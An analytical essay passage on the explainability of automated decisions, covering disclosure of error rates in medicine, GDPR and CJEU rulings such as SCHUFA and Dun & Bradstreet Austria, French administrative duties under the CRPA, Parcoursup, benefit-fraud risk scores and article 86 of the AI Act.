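This argument confuses explaining the world with explaining a model's decision. It may be impossible for anyone to understand why some people fall ill or default on loans. But a model's refusal of a particular applicant can be explained by how the program works, even if the program is entirely wrong about the world. The husky is a good counterexample to Besse's point. Telling dogs from wolves is complicated, but the classifier had found a simple shortcut, and the hard part was discovering it. The world's complexity can justify using an opaque model when that model predicts better, but the designer is still responsible for finding out what the model has learned.

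### Disclosing the risk of error

When a diagnosis depends on too many factors to explain, Besse proposes telling the patient the risk of error instead. The 2020 article compares this to surgery, where a surgeon and an anaesthetist explain the risks of an operation so that the patient can choose. A diagnosis with a 1 per cent error rate calls for a different choice from one with a 30 per cent error rate. The three authors also want the patient to know that the diagnosis came from an algorithm and whether a further test is available.

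Elsewhere in the same article, they call for a ban on opaque algorithms in health care and propose that whoever runs an algorithm must be able to explain its use to the patient in detail. A deep neural network that reads scans seems unlikely to meet that condition, so the two recommendations are in tension. In 2022 Besse repeated the advice on disclosure but not the call for a ban.

Disclosing an error rate only works if the rate is accurate. The 2020 article cites a review by Liu and colleagues, who found that very few studies of medical imaging had measured errors properly on independent data. Accuracy also depends on which patients are in the data. In 2016, 81 per cent of the people in genomic databases were still of European ancestry, so an overall error rate from such data would probably understate the risk of error for a patient of African ancestry.

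Patients also need an error rate that applies to their own result. Suppose that 100 people in 10,000 have a disease, and that a program detects 90 of them but raises a false alarm for 5 per cent of the healthy. It misses 10 cases and raises 495 false alarms, so its overall error rate is about 5 per cent. Yet of the 585 people with a positive result, only 90 are ill. A patient who hears "positive, with a 5 per cent risk of error" will think she is almost certainly ill, when the probability is about 15 per cent. Besse warns that averages mislead when an event is rare, and the same warning applies to his fallback. The doctor should state how often the program is wrong for people with this result and, where the data allow, for people like this patient.

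Barot's article supports giving users this kind of information. Professionals find it difficult to judge a bare score, because they would have to redo the calculation to propose a better one. In a 1999 experiment by Goodwin and Fildes, people who received reliable marketing forecasts mostly ignored them, and when they changed the forecasts they did no better. Barot recommends telling users about a system's known limits, the tasks it does badly and the margins of error found in testing. She also describes an experiment by Mozannar and colleagues in which people trained on selected examples of a program's successes and failures became better at deciding when to rely on it. The task was answering questions about short texts, so the result may not carry over to diagnosis, but it suggests that doctors would benefit from seeing typical mistakes as well as a percentage.

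Besse and colleagues expect that publishing error rates will make users take more responsibility outside medicine too, and help settle who is to blame when a decision goes wrong. But disclosure is effective in medicine because of informed consent, which is mostly absent elsewhere. A patient can refuse the treatment or ask for a second test, while a prisoner usually cannot decline a reoffending score. A loan applicant who learns that the bank's model is wrong in 14 per cent of cases still doesn't know whether it is wrong about her, or how to show the loan officer that it is.

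## What the GDPR and French law require

In 2018 Besse and colleagues examined what the GDPR and French law entitle a person to know about an automated decision. They concluded that the GDPR hardly deals with the transparency of algorithms, and that French law requires more, but mostly from public administrations. European judges and legislators have since changed part of what the law requires.

### Information about the "logic"

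Articles 13 to 15 of the GDPR entitle a person to know that an automated decision exists and to receive "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the consequences for her. Article 22 gives her the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on her. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if national or EU law authorises it, or if she has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, she can still give her point of view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

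Besse and colleagues think the exceptions leave the rule with little substance. Credit, housing and many other services depend on contracts, and online platforms treat use of the site as acceptance of their terms. Consent is easy to collect, but few people understand the processing well enough for their consent to mean much. The argument about contracts is too broad, because the automated decision has to be *necessary* for the contract, and a bank with loan officers could let one of them decide. Still, there was reason for pessimism, since France had banned decisions based solely on automated profiling since 1978, and they write that organisations often ignored the ban and that nobody had yet been punished for it.

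The word "explanation" appears only in recital 71 of the GDPR. Recitals form the preamble to an EU law and give the reasons for it, but they are not binding. Besse and colleagues read articles 13 to 15 as giving a right to general information that is not specific to the situation of the person concerned.

Goodman and Flaxman (2016), in *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*, had read the same articles more broadly. In the abstract, they write that people would be able to ask for an explanation of a decision about them. They start from the phrase "logic involved" in articles 13 and 14 and argue that an adequate explanation must at least show how the inputs relate to the predictions, so that people can tell which features count most, or whether the model is less likely to recommend a loan for a minority applicant. These questions are about the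 whole model, so the argument supports a right to a general explanation, not an individual one. Wachter and colleagues denied the individual right a year later, and the 2018 article largely follows them.

Goodman and Flaxman also saw that no right to information removes every obstacle to transparency. They take a list of three obstacles from Burrell: deliberate concealment, the public's lack of technical knowledge, and the mismatch between mathematics in many dimensions and human reasoning. The GDPR partly addresses concealment, and its plain language requirement helps people without technical knowledge. But a duty to inform does not remove the mismatch, which is what makes a model opaque in Besse's sense.

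### Two rulings of the EU Court

The Court of Justice of the European Union has since decided much of this dispute. Its *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023 (case C-634/21) concerned a German agency that sells credit scores to banks and maintained that the bank made the decision. According to the summary in *L'ineffectivité du droit d'accès à l'information sur les algorithmes* (Ducros, Zimmer and colleagues, 2025), the court held that the score is itself an automated decision under article 22, although it comes before the bank's answer. This applies if the lender relies heavily on the score, so a loan officer who merely signs off on it does not take the case outside article 22.

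In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22, February 2025), a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract of about ten euros a month because of an automated credit check. The Court held that article 15 entitles the customer to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result may be enough, but sending her a complex formula she could not understand is not. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's right to an explanation.

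The 2018 reading of articles 13 to 15 is therefore out of date, because the person can ask about her own case. Besse and colleagues want banks to disclose the coefficients of a readable model, but a bare list of coefficients would probably fail the Court's test. A counterfactual might pass, and a bank can produce one for a random forest as easily as for a regression. So the GDPR, as the Court reads it, does not exclude opaque models.

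### The duties of French administrations

France's original data protection act of 1978 gave everyone the right to know and contest the reasoning used in automated processing whose results affected them. According to Ducros and colleagues, this right had almost fallen out of use by the early 1990s, and CNIL played a major part in its decline.

The *loi pour une République numérique* of October 2016 introduced a requirement, for administrations only, to include a notice telling people when an individual decision about them is based on an algorithm. If the person asks, the administration must also provide the rules and main features of the processing. Companies and associations have the same right. The government opposed the notice, but the Senate insisted on it because people can't ask about an algorithm they don't know exists.

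The details are in a decree that the Journal officiel published in March 2017 as *Décret n° 2017-330 du 14 mars 2017*. The notice must state the purpose of the processing and the right to ask for more. On request, and subject to legally protected secrets, the administration must disclose in an intelligible form:

1. how far, and in what way, the algorithm contributed to the decision;
2. the data it processed and where they came from;
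3. the parameters and, where applicable, their weights, as applied to the person's situation;
4. the operations the algorithm carried out.

Suppose a public lender used the invented loan score from earlier. Under the third item, it would have to give the refused applicant the weights for income and for a past default, along with her own values, and she could redo the sum. This is very close to what the 2018 article calls an interpretable decision. If the lender instead used a forest of 500 trees that each apply ten tests to her record, it could print all 5,000 cut-offs that applied to her, but the list would hardly be intelligible.

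Law 2018-493 of June 2018, which adapted French law to the GDPR, allowed administrations to let an algorithm decide alone under certain conditions. The algorithm may not use sensitive data such as health or ethnic origin, and an administration may not decide an appeal by algorithm alone. The administration must also keep control of the processing and its changes, so that it can explain to the person "in detail and in an intelligible form" how it applied the processing to them. Besse and colleagues call this an explicit right to explanation and consider France ambitious compared with other EU countries.

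The same law also requires private companies that rely on the contract or consent exception to disclose the rules and main features on request, except for protected secrets. The co-authors object that this exemption for secrets weakens the duty considerably, and that a company could easily describe its rules without revealing its secrets.

These duties now stand in two places, the code on relations between the public and the administration (CRPA) and the amended act of 1978:

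| Duty | Current article | Applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Notice, then rules and main features on request | CRPA, L. 311-3-1 | individual decisions based on an algorithm |
| Content of the notice and the four items | CRPA, R. 311-3-1-1 and R. 311-3-1-2 | the same decisions |
| Rules of the main algorithms online | CRPA, L. 312-1-3 | larger administrations |
| Source code on request | CRPA, L. 300-2 | administrative documents in general |
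| Detailed explanation to the person | 1978 act, article 47 (formerly 10) | fully automated individual decisions |

The duty to publish online applies to public bodies with more than 50 full-time staff or, for local authorities, more than 3,500 inhabitants, according to the government guide *Les algorithmes publics* on data.gouv.fr.

### Do these duties exclude opaque models?

The 2018 law first had to pass the Conseil constitutionnel (2018), which reviews French laws against the constitution. The law's challengers argued that an administration using a self-learning algorithm would no longer know the rules behind its own decisions. The Conseil upheld the law in decision 2018-765 DC, but with limits.

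An administration may not base a decision solely on an algorithm if it cannot disclose how the algorithm works without breaching a protected secret. Kirat, Tambou and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems*, infer that this seems to exclude algorithms under intellectual property rights. Their inference depends on a catch-all clause for other secrets protected by law, because the provision the Council cites mostly lists state interests, such as defence and the detection of offences.

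Paragraph 71 sets the most important limit on learned models. An algorithm that can revise its own rules may not be the sole basis of an administrative decision unless the controller (the body responsible for the processing) checks and validates the changes. Kirat and colleagues think this seems to restrict the use of deep learning. Besse and colleagues also conclude that the law bars self-learning algorithms without human control, but they write that the law seems to hardly cover opaque models.

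The bar, as worded, does not cover most of the models Besse writes about. A bank or a benefits office trains a random forest once, and the 2018 article says that a learned model no longer changes after training. The same is true of most deep neural networks, so Kirat and colleagues treat opacity and self-revision as the same thing. An office that retrained its model every night on the day's cases, with nobody reviewing the result, could not let that model decide alone. If it retrained the model once a year, then tested and approved the new version, it would comply with the bar, even with a neural network.

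Two other passages in the decision are harder for an opaque model to satisfy. In paragraph 69 the Council describes algorithms that apply rules and criteria "defined in advance" by the controller. A trained forest's rules are fixed in advance, but the controller chose only the data, the variables and the settings. The training algorithm computed the cut-offs, so a strict judge could say that nobody defined them. The same objection would apply to a logistic regression, whose weights also come from data. This reading would therefore exclude nearly all statistical learning.

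The duty to explain in detail is a better ground for excluding opaque models. French law requires an explanation to be both detailed and intelligible, which is more than the EU Court required in the Austrian case. A list of 5,000 cut-offs is not intelligible, and a counterfactual gives little detail about how the processing worked. On this reading, the law allows fully automated decisions by a frozen regression but not by a frozen forest. This goes further than Besse and colleagues, who quote the duty but do not apply it to opaque models.

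However, the restriction covers only decisions based on the algorithm alone, which leaves a large gap. If an official looks at an opaque score and then signs the decision, article 47 does not apply. The notice and the four items should still be required, since they do not depend on full automation.

### Parcoursup

Parcoursup, the French national system for admission to higher education, shows that a decision can remain unexplained even without an opaque model. The ministry published the national program's code after problems with its predecessor, APB. But universities and schools rank their own candidates and may keep their local rules confidential. Besse and colleagues say this makes the whole process opaque and possibly discriminatory.

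Besse returned to the example in 2022. Some institutions weight applications by the candidate's *lycée*, which can put a pupil from a suburban school behind one from a city centre. Such a rule may be a single multiplication that any parent could understand, but the candidate cannot see it because the institution keeps it secret, and statistical methods for explaining opaque models do not help her.

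Parliament had provided for this in a law of March 2018, under which an institution meets its duties of notice and disclosure by telling candidates they can ask for the criteria and the educational reasons for the decision. The students' union UNEF wanted the local algorithms themselves, and in January 2020 the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, referred the matter to the Constitutional Council (Conseil constitutionnel, *Commentaire Décision n° 2020-834 QPC du 3 avril 2020*, 2020). The Council allowed the algorithms to stay confidential, but held that third parties must be able to obtain a report on the criteria and on how far an institution used algorithms to apply them. Kirat and colleagues interpret this as a French right to a general explanation, open to third parties, which would let civil society audit public algorithms.

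That seems optimistic, because a report can list "school of origin" as a criterion without giving its weight, which an auditor needs to measure the disadvantage. An ethics and science committee must also report to Parliament every year on how institutions examine applications, but that report doesn't explain to a rejected candidate the decision in her own case either.

### How administrations comply

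In 2018 Besse and colleagues thought it too early to say how effective the French rules would be. Ducros and colleagues have since provided discouraging evidence. In 2023 their group asked for information about 14 algorithms, some of which belonged to private companies. The algorithms ranged from a metro turnstile to a program that estimates the risk of tax fraud. The group got six substantive replies, and only one was positive. Pôle emploi, the public employment service, sent the source code of a program that prioritises jobseekers' emails.

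They then collected 163 rulings from June 2022 to August 2024 in which a French administrative court dealt with article L. 311-3-1. All but two concerned social benefits, mostly demands by a benefits office for repayment. Many of the claimants in these repayment cases suspected that they had been selected for inspection because of a risk score. Only one claimant, in the court of Cergy-Pontoise in December 2022, won on the ground that the notice was missing.

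The courts usually separate the score from the decision. The algorithm selects the file, an inspector examines it, and the demand for repayment is based on the inspector's findings. Many judges therefore hold that the decision was not based on an algorithm. Eight rulings went further and treated the article as if it covered only fully automated decisions. Five faulted the claimant for failing to prove that an algorithm was involved, even though the notice should have disclosed this.

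The legislature caused part of the confusion. The Senate's law committee wanted any decision without the required notice to be void. The government instead put this penalty into the provision on fully automated decisions, although it explained in the Assemblée nationale's *Amendement n° 10* (2018) that L. 311-3-1 also covers other decisions. In the most common case, where a score guides an official, the notice is therefore required, but omitting it carries no explicit penalty.

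These figures need some care because one lawyer, Pierre-Henry Desfarges, represented the claimants in 90 per cent of the cases and used the missing notice as one of several arguments for cancelling a debt. The rulings show a lot about how courts treat the notice but little about how they would treat somebody who asked for an explanation and got a bad one. The 14 requests are a more direct test of that, but the sample is small.

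*SCHUFA* might help claimants, because that case also involved a score that came before a human decision. Ducros and colleagues doubt that a court could use the ruling to treat the score and the repayment demand as one decision, and suggest that claimants challenge the targeting itself. A score that leads only to an inspection also may not affect a person as much as one that determines whether they get a loan.

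A pending case could clarify this. A coalition that includes La Quadrature du Net, a digital rights association, is challenging the risk score of CNAF, the national family benefits fund, before the Conseil d'État. According to La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026), CNAF had refused to disclose the code of the score in use, then published it on 15 January 2026. The published code is for a model in use only since that month. In a court filing, La Quadrature du Net (2026) reports that it had to ask separately for the 2018 model, which was in use at the time of the contested decision, and had received no reply. People scored by the old model cannot learn from the new code why they were selected, so the duty to explain has little effect unless administrations keep earlier versions.

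### The AI Act and the affected person

In his 2022 article on the draft AI Act, Besse approved of several of its duties, including documentation and logging a system's operation. The draft also required designers to declare a system's performance, whereas the 2018 article had found no law that mentioned error rates. His main complaint was that article 13 of the draft provided information to the user, not the affected person, who would have only article 22 of the GDPR to protect her.

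He traced this to the draft's product safety model. A manufacturer owes its customer a product that works as described, and the customer for a credit score is the bank. Besse found it odd that a lift with rudimentary logic would need certification by an outside body, while the makers of most systems for justice, employment or credit could declare their own compliance. He also asked who, apart from the user, could see the documentation, which he relied on to detect discrimination.

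French medical law similarly gives professionals and patients different information. According to Kirat and colleagues, the bioethics law of August 2021 requires designers of certain medical algorithms to make them explainable to the health professionals who use them. The patient must be told that an algorithm was used and what interpretation it produced.

The final AI Act, adopted in 2024, partly addresses Besse's complaint. Article 86 gives the affected person a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer, the Act's new term for what Besse calls the user. The explanations must cover the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The right covers most of the high-risk uses that concerned him, including credit, recruitment and public benefits. Unlike article 22 of the GDPR, it also applies when a human makes the final decision with the system's help.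 The right was originally due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU has since reopened the timetable for high-risk systems in its "digital omnibus".

Much will depend on what courts accept as the "main elements" of a decision. A bank could tell a refused applicant that her score counted for most of the decision and was below the threshold, without saying what had lowered it. If the bank relied heavily on the score, she could use the GDPR and the Austrian ruling to seek that explanation. If the loan officer had given real weight to other factors, article 22 would probably not apply, and she would have only article 86.
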